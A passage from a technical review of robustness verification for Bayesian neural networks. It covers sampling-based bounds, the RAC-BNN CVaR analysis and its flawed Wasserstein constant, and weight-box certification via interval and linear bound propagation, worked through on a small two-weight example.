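Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST handwritten digits and a German traffic-sign dataset. They ran a formal verifier only in the smallest experiment, on two randomly chosen images and a fully connected network with 512 hidden nodes that distinguishes ones from sevens. Because the verifier scaled poorly, they let the adversary change only a small part of each image.

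They then mapped how the robustness probability $p_1$ varied with the size of the perturbation and the tolerance δ. It changed gradually for HMC and somewhat less gradually for variational inference. For dropout it jumped from 1 to 0, which means that nearly all the sampled networks failed at the same point. The three methods had similar accuracy on this task. The paper's explanation is that dropout underestimates the model's uncertainty in adversarial settings, which is plausible, though two images are weak evidence for it.

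For the full ten-digit task and the traffic signs, they replaced the verifier with two gradient-based attacks, run against each sampled network separately. The traffic-sign network distinguishes two kinds of sign and has about 4.3 million weights, many more than in the verified experiment. This illustrates that the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the network. But a network that survives both attacks may still have a counterexample, so these results only put an upper limit on robustness and certify nothing about $T$.

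On 50 MNIST images, the robustness estimates for dropout, and to a lesser extent for variational inference, clustered near 0 and 1, while those for HMC stayed closer to the middle. Weak attacks consistently failed against dropout, but HMC did relatively better under strong attacks. HMC also had the highest estimated robustness on the traffic signs, though its accuracy was lower in some cases.

These comparisons used $p_2$, which is low for images that the BNN is unsure about, even without an attack. The HMC network was about 87% accurate on MNIST, which is low for this dataset, so some of its middling $p_2$ values probably reflect uncertainty about the unperturbed images.

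The computation took 120 seconds per image on average and covered at most 292 networks. At that rate, the same attacks would take at least three hours per image to reach an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence.

### Driving in a simulator

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) applies the same Chernoff bound to a BNN that steers a simulated car from camera images. It estimates two probabilities, neither of which involves an input set $T$.

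One measure is the probability that the car stays within safe limits for a whole journey. Each sample is a complete run of the simulator, and estimating the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. The other measure, called real-time decision confidence, is the posterior probability that a sampled network's steering angle lies within a tolerance of the BNN's chosen angle for the current image. It can reveal disagreement that an average hides. For example, if half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean angle points straight at the obstacle, but hardly any network produces an angle close to that mean.

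The researchers used low confidence as a signal to slow down or stop. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car. When confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed and alerted its operator, and below 0.6 it braked and handed over control. In an unfamiliar setting, these thresholds raised the estimated probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90, each with an error of 0.05. In the setting where the BNN had been trained, the car was safe in every run and never handed over control.

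On a roundabout, without the stopping rule, the estimated probability of staying within the safe limits across weather conditions was 0.91 for variational inference, 0.766 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout. Only dropout had a perfect score in the training weather, but its overall estimate fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the researchers included rain. These estimates therefore depend heavily on which conditions the simulator samples and how often.

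That is reasonable for a driving test, but it is a different kind of guarantee from adversarial robustness. An attacker who alters the camera image could make most of the networks output the same wrong angle, and decision confidence would then be high.

### Sampling the inputs as well

RAC-BNN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, samples both inputs and networks. It produces a region that contains most of the BNN's outputs and estimates the CVaR, the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

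The region is a template polytope, a shape whose sides face directions chosen in advance. If the rows of a matrix $V$ hold $L$ such directions and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the sampled outputs, the method pushes each side outwards until it touches the furthest sample:

$$\hat{\mathcal{Y}} = \{z : Vz \le \theta\}, \qquad \theta_i = \max_k\, V_i\, y_k.$$

(Here θ is a vector of positions, unrelated to the error above.) With probability at least $1 - \beta_1$, a newly sampled output falls outside this region with probability at most $\epsilon_1$, provided that

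$$N \ge \frac{1.582}{\epsilon_1}\,\big(n + L - \ln \beta_1\big),$$

where $n$ is now the number of output dimensions and 1.582 is the rounded value of $e/(e-1)$. For two outputs, 16 directions and $\epsilon_1 = \beta_1 = 0.05$, this gives 665 samples, the number in the paper.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call the region a sound approximation of the output set, which is too strong because up to 5% of the random outputs may lie outside it. They change this to "probabilistically sound" in the abstract of the conference version, accepted in October 2025, but the guarantee still covers only random inputs.

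A network can appear very stable under random noise and still fail under a coordinated change of the same maximum size per pixel. For example, if a score is the average of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST image, an adversary who raises every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. Independent uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 on each pixel typically changes the score by about 0.002.

### Does the CVaR bound hold?

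To bound the error of the estimated CVaR, Zhang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that moving an output by some distance changes its score by at most $L_0$ times that distance. If $W_1$ separates the sampled distribution from the true one, the two CVaRs differ by at most

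$$\frac{L_0}{\alpha}\, W_1.$$

The division by α allows for the possibility that all the movement takes place within the worst share of outcomes.

They then need a bound on $W_1$ itself. They take it from Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, for outputs in $n$ dimensions whose range has diameter ρ,

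$$W_1 \le \rho\left(C^* N^{-1/n} + \sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}\; N^{-1/2}\right), \qquad C^* = \sqrt{n\,2^{\,n-2}}\,\left(2 + \frac{1}{1-2^{\,1-n/2}}\right).$$

Boskos and colleagues prove this result for $W_1$ only in dimension $n \geq 3$, but Zhang and colleagues apply it to the score, which is a single number, so $n = 1$. The constant $C^*$ is then −0.29, which can't be right because the term containing it is supposed to bound an average distance, and an average distance can't be negative. At $n = 2$ the formula divides by zero.

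For MNIST, the paper gives a sample size of 2,520 for an error of $H = 0.1$ at 95% confidence with α = 1. One can reproduce this figure by flipping the sign of the negative fraction, which makes $C^*$ equal +3.12, and setting $L_0\rho$ to 2, the full range of the score.

Even with the sign corrected, the first term shrinks too fast because it is proportional to $1/N$. Consider a score that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With 2,520 samples, the average Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is about 0.016, but the corrected term allows only 0.0025. For single numbers the general rate is $N^{-1/2}$, which Boskos and colleagues also state, though without explicit constants. They mention that one can treat low-dimensional data as if it had more dimensions, but this gives a looser bound. Treating the MNIST score as three-dimensional would require about 20 million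 samples.

Fortunately, a different argument rescues the sample sizes. For single numbers, $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. At each point the sampled curve has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, so the average $W_1$ is at most $\rho/(2\sqrt N)$. Replacing one sample changes $W_1$ by at most $\rho/N$. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the fluctuation of any quantity with such bounded differences, then gives

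$$W_1 \le \frac{\rho}{\sqrt N}\left(\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \beta$. For the MNIST case this requires 1,189 samples, fewer than half of the stated 2,520. The other sample sizes in the paper have a similar margin. The choice of inequality does matter: combining the corrected average with the looser second term of the original lemma would require 3,476 samples, and 2,520 would not be enough. For the ordinary average (α = 1), Hoeffding's inequality needs only 738 and makes the Wasserstein distance unnecessary.

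This repair assumes the outputs are independent. The paper describes drawing a group of inputs $x_i$ and a group of networks $w_j$, then computing outputs $y_{ij} = f(x_i, w_j)$. If this means running every network on every input, the outputs are not independent, because many share a network. For example, 50 inputs and 50 networks give 2,500 outputs but only 50 draws from the posterior. If nearly all the variation came from the weights, the bound would be about 0.49 instead of 0.1. Drawing a new network for each input avoids this sharing.

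### What RAC-BNN found, and its comparison with BNN-DP

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report a CVaR close to −1 under random noise, rotation and changes of contrast, even for the worst quarter of outcomes. (A score of −1 is a confident correct answer and 1 a confident mistake.) The results for Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing, are more interesting:

| Share of worst outcomes, α | Noise up to 0.1 | Rotation up to 15° | Contrast |
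|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all outcomes) | −0.191 | −0.119 | −0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.525 | 0.562 |
| 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.849 |

All values have an error of ±0.1. The bottom row makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the negative averages in the top row as overall certified robustness. Under noise, the worst quarter averages at least 0.785 after allowing for the error. Since no score exceeds 1, at least 78% of that quarter must be mistakes, which is more than 19% of all outcomes.

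The paper also compares RAC-BNN with BNN-DP, the method by which Adams and colleagues bound the averaged prediction over all of $T$. The measure is the gap between the upper and lower bounds, with smaller gaps counting as better:

| Method | 1D noisy sine | Robot arm (Kin8nm) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN-DP | 0.065 (6.1 s) | 0.137 (7.9 s) | 1.572 (25.0 s) |
| RAC-BNN, $H = 0.1$ | 0.2 (0.8 s) | 0.2 (1.0 s) | 0.2 (1.1 s) |
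| RAC-BNN, $H = 0.05$ | 0.1 (1.6 s) | 0.1 (1.9 s) | 0.1 (4.1 s) |

The gaps in the MNIST column measure different things, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from them that their bounds are up to 93.6% tighter. The RAC-BNN gap is the width of a confidence interval for an average over random inputs. It is always $2H$, and the user chooses $H$, so a very fragile network gets the same 0.1 as a robust one, and more samples would reduce it to 0.01 for either. The BNN-DP gap has to contain every value that the averaged prediction takes as the adversary varies the input within $T$, so it would stay large for a sensitive network even if the method were exact.

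The comparison shows that BNN-DP's bounds on MNIST are of little use in this setting, since the gap is 1.572 on a scale only 2 wide, but not that sampling can replace them. For a CVaR that covers an adversary, one would sample only the networks and have a verifier bound the worst score over $T$ for each. This would require the same number of samples, but each would need a verification instead of a single run of the network.

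## How do boxes in weight space give a bound that holds with certainty?

Checking a sampled network covers only one weight vector, which has probability zero under a Gaussian posterior, so guarantees from sampling hold only with a chosen confidence. Wicker and colleagues (2020) verify a whole weight box at once, meaning all the weight vectors in which each weight lies in its own interval. A box has positive probability, and for a mean-field Gaussian posterior, a formula gives that probability without sampling error.

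The 2020 method gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Wicker and colleagues' extended version, published at the Formal Methods conference in 2024, adds an upper bound and bounds on the averaged prediction.

### Safe regions of weight space

Call the set of safe weights $H$ and the set of all other weights $K$. Write $P(R)$ for the posterior probability, or mass, of a region $R$ of weight space. Then

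$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = P(H) = 1 - P(K).$$

Any part of $H$ has at most the mass of the whole. So if $H_1, H_2, \dots$ are non-overlapping boxes that one can prove to lie inside $H$, and $K_1, K_2, \dots$ are non-overlapping boxes inside $K$, then

$$\sum_i P(H_i) \ \le\ P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) \ \le\ 1 - \sum_i P(K_i).$$

The lower bound treats all weights outside the proven boxes as unsafe, and the upper bound treats them as safe.

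The two-weight network $f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$ is small enough to do by hand. Both weights are standard normal, outputs up to 1 are safe, and for now the only input is $x = 1$. Three boxes are easy to prove safe:

| Weight box | Outputs at $x = 1$ | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1 \le 0$, any $w_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $w_1 > 0$, $w_2 \le 0$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $0 < w_1 \le 1$, $0 < w_2 \le 1$ | between 0 and 1 | 0.1165 |

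In the first box, the inner ReLU outputs zero, so the value of $w_2$ doesn't matter. In the second, multiplying by $w_2$ gives a negative number or zero, so the outer ReLU outputs zero. In the unit square, the output is a product of two numbers no greater than 1, so it is at most 1 too. The masses of the boxes add up to 0.8665, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.8665. The true value is about 0.948, and the difference of 0.081 is the mass of the safe weights that lie outside the square but below the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = 1$.

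The upper bound uses the box where both weights are at least 1. Every network in it outputs more than 1, except the one at the corner $(1, 1)$, which has probability zero. This box has mass 0.025, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.975.

### The algorithm

With thousands of weights, choosing boxes by hand is hopeless. The algorithm for the lower bound places them around random draws from the posterior:

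1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary between $w'_j - v_j$ and $w'_j + v_j$.
3. Propagate $T$ and the weight box through the network together, which gives limits on the output for every input in $T$ and every weight vector in the box.
4. Keep the box if all outputs within these limits belong to $S$.
5. After $N$ draws, compute the total mass of the boxes kept, counting any overlap only once.

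Suppose $T = [0.9, 1.1]$ in the two-weight example and the half-width $v_j$ is 0.5 for both weights. If the first draw is $(0.5, 0.4)$, the box is $[0, 1] \times [-0.1, 0.9]$. The hidden neuron's value then lies between 0 and 1.1, so the output is at most $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. The algorithm keeps this box, which has a mass of 0.121.

If the second draw is $(1, 0.8)$, the box is $[0.5, 1.5] \times [0.3, 1.3]$, and its largest output is $1.5 \times 1.1 \times 1.3$, or about 2.1. The algorithm discards this box even though the sampled network is safe, with a largest output of 0.88. A box with half-width 0.05 around the same draw would pass, with a largest output of 0.98, but its mass would be only 0.0007. A wider box covers more of the posterior but is more likely to fail the test.

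The half-width depends on a parameter γ, the weight margin. The pseudocode in both versions sets the half-width to γ times each weight's variance, but the preprint by Wicker and colleagues reports the margins in its experiments in standard deviations. The difference is large when the posterior is narrow. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 2.5, an interval centred on the mean covers 98.8% of the weight's probability if the half-width is 2.5 standard deviations, but 19.7% if it is 2.5 times the variance.

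Of the hand-picked boxes, only the square needs adjusting for $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, because networks in the first two still output 0 for every input. In the square, the worst input is 1.1, so the product $w_1 w_2$ must not exceed $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$. This shortens the square's side to 0.953 and reduces its mass to 0.1088. The lower bound becomes 0.859, while the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ drops from 0.948 to 0.941.

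### Intervals for both weights and activations

Step 3 is a generalisation of interval bound propagation (IBP). When the weights are fixed, the sign of each weight determines which end of the activation's interval to use. When a weight $w$ varies as well, IBP has to bound the product of $w$ and an activation $z$. For a fixed $w$ the product is linear in $z$, so its smallest and largest values lie at the ends of the interval for $z$. The same is true with $w$ and $z$ exchanged, so the extremes over both intervals must lie at one of the four corners:

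$$\min\{w^L z^L,\ w^L z^U,\ w^U z^L,\ w^U z^U\} \ \le\ wz \ \le\ \max\{w^L z^L,\ w^L z^U,\ w^U z^L,\ w^U z^U\},$$

where $L$ and $U$ mark the lower and upper ends. For example, if $w$ lies in $[1.9, 2.1]$ and $z$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$, the corners are 0.76, 1.14, 0.84 and 1.26, so the product lies in $[0.76, 1.26]$. With $w$ fixed at 2 it would lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$.

A neuron's lower limit before activation is the sum of the lower limits of its products and its bias, and its upper limit is the sum of their upper limits. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both limits gives the interval for the next layer. Wicker and colleagues handle functions that both rise and fall by splitting them into pieces that do only one or the other. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ from the first section, with $a \in [0.4, 0.6]$ and $b \in [0.1, 0.3]$, fixed weights gave the interval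 $[0.5, 1.1]$. If each weight can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the lower limit is $0.76 - 1.1 \times 0.3 = 0.43$ and the upper limit is $1.26 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 1.17$.

These limits are exact for one neuron. They are also exact for the entire two-weight network, because $x$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ each occur only once in its formula. All the looseness in that example comes from using too few boxes. In a larger network, the hidden neurons share inputs and earlier weights, and IBP does not account for this sharing.

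The same problem arises when comparing the scores of two classes. Suppose that a hidden neuron $h$ lies in $[1, 2]$, that the true class's score is $w_c h$ with $w_c \in [0.9, 1.1]$, and that the rival's is $w_i h$ with $w_i \in [0.4, 0.6]$. Computed separately, the intervals for the two scores are $[0.9, 2.2]$ and $[0.4, 1.2]$, which overlap, so the proof fails. But the true class's lead is $(w_c - w_i)h$, which is at least 0.3 because $w_c - w_i$ is at least 0.3 and $h$ is at least 1.

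In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues use this by stopping the propagation at the last hidden layer and combining the inequalities that define $S$ with the output weights. This takes little extra work and can keep boxes that the simpler test would discard.

If $T$ is not a box, one can enclose it in a box, because a proof for the larger set also covers $T$. $T$ may also consist of several boxes, as it does for two of the collision-avoidance properties in the 2020 paper. Wicker and colleagues bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each part and combine the results with the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. Three parts with a bound of 0.99 each give 0.97. It would be better to test each weight box on all three parts and keep it only if it passes every time, since the resulting bound applies to the whole of $T$.

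### Linear bounds and McCormick's inequalities

Linear bound propagation (LBP) preserves some of the dependence that IBP loses. With fixed weights, only the activation functions need linear limits. With uncertain weights, the products $wz$ need them too, and Wicker and colleagues take them from McCormick's inequalities, a tool from non-convex optimisation. Since $w - w^L$ and $z - z^L$ are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives

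$$wz \ \ge\ w^L z + z^L w - w^L z^L.$$

In the same way, $(w^U - w)(z - z^L) \ge 0$ gives

$$wz \ \le\ w^U z + z^L w - w^U z^L.$$

Both right-hand sides are linear in $w$ and $z$. For $w \in [1.9, 2.1]$ and $z \in [0.4, 0.6]$, the lower function is $1.9z + 0.4w - 0.76$. Its minimum is 0.76, which is also the lower bound from IBP, so the linear function does not improve on IBP for a single product.

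The gain comes from combining products that share a variable. Let $u = w_1 x$ and $v = w_2 x$ with $x \in [0.4, 0.6]$, $w_1 \in [1.9, 2.1]$ and $w_2 \in [0.9, 1.1]$, and suppose we want a lower limit for $u - v$. IBP subtracts the largest $v$, which is 0.66, from the smallest $u$, which is 0.76, and gets 0.10. These extremes occur at different values of $x$, so they can't happen together. McCormick's inequalities give

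$$u - v \ \ge\ (1.9x + 0.4w_1 - 0.76) - (1.1x + 0.4w_2 - 0.44) = 0.8x + 0.4w_1 - 0.4w_2 - 0.32.$$

The two terms in $x$ have partly cancelled. The minimum of the right-hand side is 0.32, which is also the true minimum.

In a full network, LBP alternates between two steps. For each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, it encloses the function between two straight lines. If the input $\zeta$ lies in $[-1, 3]$, for example, the upper line is $0.75(\zeta + 1)$ and the lower line can be zero. For the next layer's products, it applies McCormick's inequalities and replaces each activation $z$ with its linear bound. The result remains linear because the inequalities multiply $z$ only by a known constant, $w^L$ or $w^U$. If that constant is negative, the lower bound on the product uses the upper bound on $z$, and vice versa.

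This yields two linear functions of all the inputs and weights, one that bounds the network's output from below and one that bounds it from above. Their extremes are easy to find, because the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that variable's interval to use.

LBP isn't always tighter than IBP. If $w$ and $z$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, LBP's lower function is $-z - w - 1$, which can be as low as −3, although the product $wz$ is never below −1. Pixel values and ReLU activations are never negative, so this problem mainly affects data rescaled to have a mean of zero. Computing both limits and using the tighter one at each neuron avoids the problem.

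### The mass of a box

Under a mean-field Gaussian posterior the weights are independent, so the mass of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities:

$$P(R) = \prod_{j} \frac12\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_j^U - \mu_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_j}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_j^L - \mu_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

The error function erf is a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Each dimension of the unit square contributes a factor of $\frac12[\mathrm{erf}(0.707) - \mathrm{erf}(0)] = 0.3413$, and squaring it gives the 0.1165 in the table.

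This formula doesn't apply if the weights are correlated or the posterior isn't Gaussian. Wicker and colleagues suggest computing the mass by Monte Carlo sampling in such cases. The test in step 4 is still a proof, but the mass is only an estimate, so the bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ becomes statistical. A bound that holds with certainty would need a guaranteed lower limit on the mass.

### Overlapping boxes

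Boxes around random draws may overlap, so adding up their masses can count some weights more than once. In the two-weight example with $x = 1$, the rectangles $A = [0,2] \times [0,0.5]$ and $B = [0,0.5] \times [0,2]$ and the unit square $C$ are all safe, because the largest product in each is 1. Their masses are 0.0914, 0.0914 and 0.1165, which add up to 0.2993. Adding the 0.75 from the two infinite boxes gives 1.049, which is impossible for a probability.

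Inclusion–exclusion corrects this by subtracting the mass of each pairwise overlap, adding back the triple overlaps, and so on:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big) = \sum_i P(H_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(H_i \cap H_j) + \sum_{i<j<k} P(H_i \cap H_j \cap H_k) - \cdots$$

The overlap of several boxes is itself a box or empty, so the product formula gives its mass. Here the pairwise overlaps have a total mass of 0.1674, and the triple overlap has a mass of 0.0367. The three rectangles therefore cover a mass of 0.1686, and the lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ rises from 0.8665 to 0.9186.

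The full formula has $2^M - 1$ terms for $M$ boxes, which is 1,023 for ten boxes and over a million for twenty. Wicker and colleagues therefore use Bonferroni's inequalities, which bound the true mass when the formula is cut off early. The result is at most the true mass after an even number of sums and at least the true mass after an odd number. (Their printed formula has the signs reversed.) Sound lower and upper bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ both require stopping after an even number, the upper bound because it subtracts the mass of the unsafe boxes from 1 and must not subtract too much. In the example, stopping after the pairs gives $0.2993 - 0.1674 = 0.1319$, and the bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.882.

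This shortcut fails when many boxes overlap heavily. Ten nearly identical boxes of mass $m$ have 45 pairwise overlaps of about the same mass, so the truncated sum is about $10m - 45m = -35m$. The mass of the largest box is always a sound bound, and it would be a better one here.

The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes one dimension at a time until none overlap. The merged region must contain only weights that some box has covered. Replacing $A$ and $B$ with the smallest box around both would give $[0,2] \times [0,2]$, which includes the weight pair $(2, 2)$ with an output of 4. Cutting the union into non-overlapping boxes is sound, but the number of pieces can grow quickly in high dimensions. Another option is to reject any draw whose box overlaps an earlier one, but Wicker and colleagues consider this too slow when there are many draws and parameters.

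### Proving that a box is unsafe

The upper bound requires a proof that every network in a box fails somewhere in $T$. One input that makes them all fail is enough. Wicker and colleagues run a gradient attack on the sampled network at the centre of the box to find an input $x_{\text{adv}}$. They then propagate the weight box with the input fixed at $x_{\text{adv}}$. If all outputs within the resulting limits lie outside $S$, the box is unsafe.

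A weak attack can loosen the upper bound but can't invalidate it, because the attack is only used to choose an input and the proof comes from propagation. With $T = [0.9, 1.1]$ in the two-weight example, an attack on a network with two large positive weights would find $x = 1.1$. At that input, all networks with both weights above 0.953 output more than 1. This region has a mass of 0.029, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ lies between 0.859 and 0.971.

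A box can contain only unsafe networks and still not pass this test. If half of the networks fail only at one end of $T$ and the rest only at the other end, no single input proves the whole box unsafe. Splitting the box into smaller ones may help.

### Posteriors that are lists of networks

The 2020 paper treats the list of weight vectors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as a set of draws from a continuous distribution, so the mass of a box would need Monte Carlo estimation. In the extended version, Wicker and colleagues treat the list itself as the posterior. If it contains $M$ different vectors, each has a probability of $1/M$, and setting the margin γ to zero turns each box into a single point:

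$$R_i = [w_i, w_i], \qquad P(R_i) = 1/M.$$

If a box is a single point, its weights are fixed numbers, so an ordinary verifier can check it without the four-corner rule or McCormick's inequalities. Different points can't overlap, so Bonferroni's inequalities aren't needed either.

Suppose the list for the two-weight network contains the four vectors $(-0.4, 1.2)$, $(0.7, 0.9)$, $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(1.3, 1.1)$. Over $T = [0.9, 1.1]$ their largest outputs are 0, 0.69, 0.83 and 1.57. Three of the vectors are safe, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly 0.75.

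Verifying one point in weight space doesn't verify its neighbours, so each network on the list needs its own check. If one checks 100 out of 500 networks and finds them all safe, the bound that holds with certainty is only 0.2.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

To bound the averaged prediction, Wicker and colleagues use boxes without sorting them into safe and unsafe ones. Let $J_1, J_2, \dots$ be any non-overlapping boxes. The average probability of class $c$ is at least

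$$D^L_c = \sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x \in T,\ w \in J_i} \sigma_c(f^w(x)) \ +\ \sigma^L\Big(1 - \sum_i P(J_i)\Big).$$

Within each box, the formula replaces every network's output with the lowest output that any network in the box can produce. The last term assigns the lowest possible output, $\sigma^L$, to the weights outside all the boxes; for softmax probabilities, $\sigma^L$ is 0. The upper bound $D^U_c$ uses the maximum in each box and assigns the highest possible output, 1, to the weights outside the boxes.

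The minimum over a box comes from the propagated limits on the scores. The true class's softmax probability is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and the other scores are at their upper limits:

$$\frac{e^{y_c^L}}{e^{y_c^L} + \sum_{l \ne c} e^{y_l^U}}.$$

For example, suppose the true class's score lies in $[2, 3]$ and the other two classes' scores lie in $[0, 1]$ and $[-1, 0.5]$. The true class's probability is at least 0.63, using scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and at most 0.94, using scores of 3, 0 and $-1$.

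The two-weight network becomes a classifier if the true class has a fixed score of 1 and $f_w(x)$ is the score of its only rival. At $x = 1$, the two infinite boxes give the rival a score of 0, so the true class has a probability of 0.731. In the unit square the rival's score is at most 1, so the true class has at least 0.5. The uncovered weights count as 0. Hence

$$D^L_c = 0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.1165 \times 0.5 + 0.1335 \times 0 = 0.607.$$

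The exact average is about 0.70. For $T = [0.9, 1.1]$ the bound is 0.603, which is above one half, so the decision is robust. A box that is useless for $P_{\text{safe}}$ can still improve this bound. In the box $[0.5, 1.5] \times [0.3, 1.3]$, which the algorithm discarded earlier, the true class's probability never falls below 0.24, so the box contributes at least 0.24 times its mass.

Overlapping boxes again need a correction. If the true class has at least probability $m_1$ in one box and at least $m_2$ in another, both limits hold where the boxes overlap, so it is enough to subtract the overlap's mass times the smaller of $m_1$ and $m_2$ from the sum. Wicker and colleagues subtract the overlap's mass times the larger one, which is also sound but gives a looser bound.

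Wicker and colleagues write that the bound for regression follows in the same way, with the softmax replaced by the network's raw output. But raw outputs are unbounded, so $\sigma^L$ is minus infinity, and the formula gives no finite lower or upper limit for the mean if any weights are left uncovered. Finitely many finite boxes always leave some weights uncovered when the posterior is Gaussian. The method does work for regression when the posterior is a list of HMC samples, because the boxes can cover all of them. For a Gaussian posterior, one would need a separate argument to limit how much extreme weights can contribute to the mean.

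The median, which is the best decision under absolute error, is easier to bound because extreme values don't affect it. To find an upper limit for the median, Wicker and colleagues order the boxes by their largest output and treat the uncovered weights as having infinitely large outputs. They then add up the masses, starting from the lowest box, until the total reaches one half. The largest output of the box at that point is the limit. This requires the boxes to cover more than half of the posterior. In the regression version of the two-weight example, the two infinite boxes have a total mass of 0.75 and always output 0, so the median is 0 throughout $T$.

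The bound on the averaged prediction can stay loose even with smaller boxes and exact propagation. The formula takes the minimum over $T$ separately for each box, so it has the same weakness as averaging the lower limits of sampled networks. In the earlier example with three networks that each miss the true class at a different input, the box method would fail to certify the decision however long it ran. Splitting $T$ into smaller pieces and bounding each separately can fix this, because the adversary has fewer inputs to choose from in each piece. In that example, three pieces with one input each would be enough.

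### Computational cost

The algorithm runs one propagation per draw, so its running time grows linearly with the number of draws $N$. For a network with $K$ hidden layers whose largest weight matrix is $n \times m$, Wicker and colleagues give the running time of one propagation as $O(Knm)$ for IBP and $O(K^2nm)$ for LBP. The mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight.

For a Gaussian posterior with IBP, Wicker and colleagues state a total running time of $O(N n_w K n m)$, where $n_w$ is the number of weights. This multiplies the time to propagate a box by the time to compute its mass. The algorithm does these one after the other for each box, so the times should be added, which gives $O(N(n_w + Knm))$. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 101,770 weights and biases, the stated formula overestimates the work per box by a factor of roughly 50,000.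 Correcting for overlaps takes additional computation, because each pair of boxes requires another product over all the weights.

The number of boxes, $N$, is a bigger concern than the computation each one requires. Wicker and colleagues estimate that $N$ must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the same accuracy. That estimate is probably optimistic, because each additional weight multiplies a box's probability mass by another factor below one.

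## How tight are the box bounds, and which published figures stand?

A weight box adds to a bound only as much posterior probability as it contains, and in a network of ordinary size this can be almost nothing. Take a mean-field Gaussian posterior with $n$ weights and a box that extends λ standard deviations to either side in every weight. Its mass is at most

$$p_\lambda^{\,n}, \qquad p_\lambda = \mathrm{erf}\big(\lambda/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

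where $p_\lambda$ is the probability that a normal variable lies within λ standard deviations of its mean. The box reaches this maximum only if its centre is the posterior mean. $N$ boxes of the same size hold at most $N p_\lambda^{\,n}$ between them, and less if they overlap.

At λ = 3, a box excludes only 0.27% of each weight's probability, but with 1,000 weights its mass is at most 0.067. Batten and colleagues use this example to explain why fixed-size boxes fail in large networks. These figures are a best case because they assume a box centred on the mean, whereas the algorithm centres its boxes on random draws. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw, so a randomly centred box covers on average only $\mathrm{erf}(\lambda/2)$ of each weight's probability.

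| Half-width λ | 1,000 weights, centred at the mean | 1,000 weights, random centre (average) | 101,770 weights, centred at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 10⁻²⁰⁵⁸ |
| 3 | 0.067 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The last column is for an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. A box centred at the mean needs λ ≈ 4.9 to hold a mass of 0.9, and a randomly centred one needs λ ≈ 6.9 on average. Using more boxes instead of wider ones is impractical, because with λ = 3 it would take more than $10^{119}$ boxes to reach 0.9.

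The lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ cannot exceed the total posterior mass of the boxes, even if every network in the posterior is safe. A high bound therefore requires wide boxes, which are harder to prove safe.

How much harder certification becomes depends on the size of the standard deviations. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the values in an MNIST digit sum to about 100. If each weight has a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, a half-width of 6.9 standard deviations can shift a hidden neuron's input by about 0.007, which hardly matters. If the standard deviation is $10^{-3}$, the shift can be 0.7. A BNN is therefore much easier to certify when its posterior is so narrow that the BNN is nearly an ordinary network.

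### Boxes that grow

A fixed half-width has to suit every input and every draw. Batten and colleagues instead let each box grow until the proof fails. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), draws a weight vector and uses LBP to test a small box around it, with a half-width of λ standard deviations. If the box passes, PIE tests half-widths of 2λ, 3λ and so on, and keeps the last box that passed.

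In the two-weight example with $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, PIE with steps of 0.05 would find both half-widths that worked earlier, 0.5 around the draw $(0.5, 0.4)$ and 0.05 around $(1, 0.8)$.

The second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), also changes the shape of the box. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the safety margin with respect to weight $j$, where the margin is, for example, the true class's lead over a rival at the unperturbed input. GIE extends the box further in the directions that don't reduce the margin:

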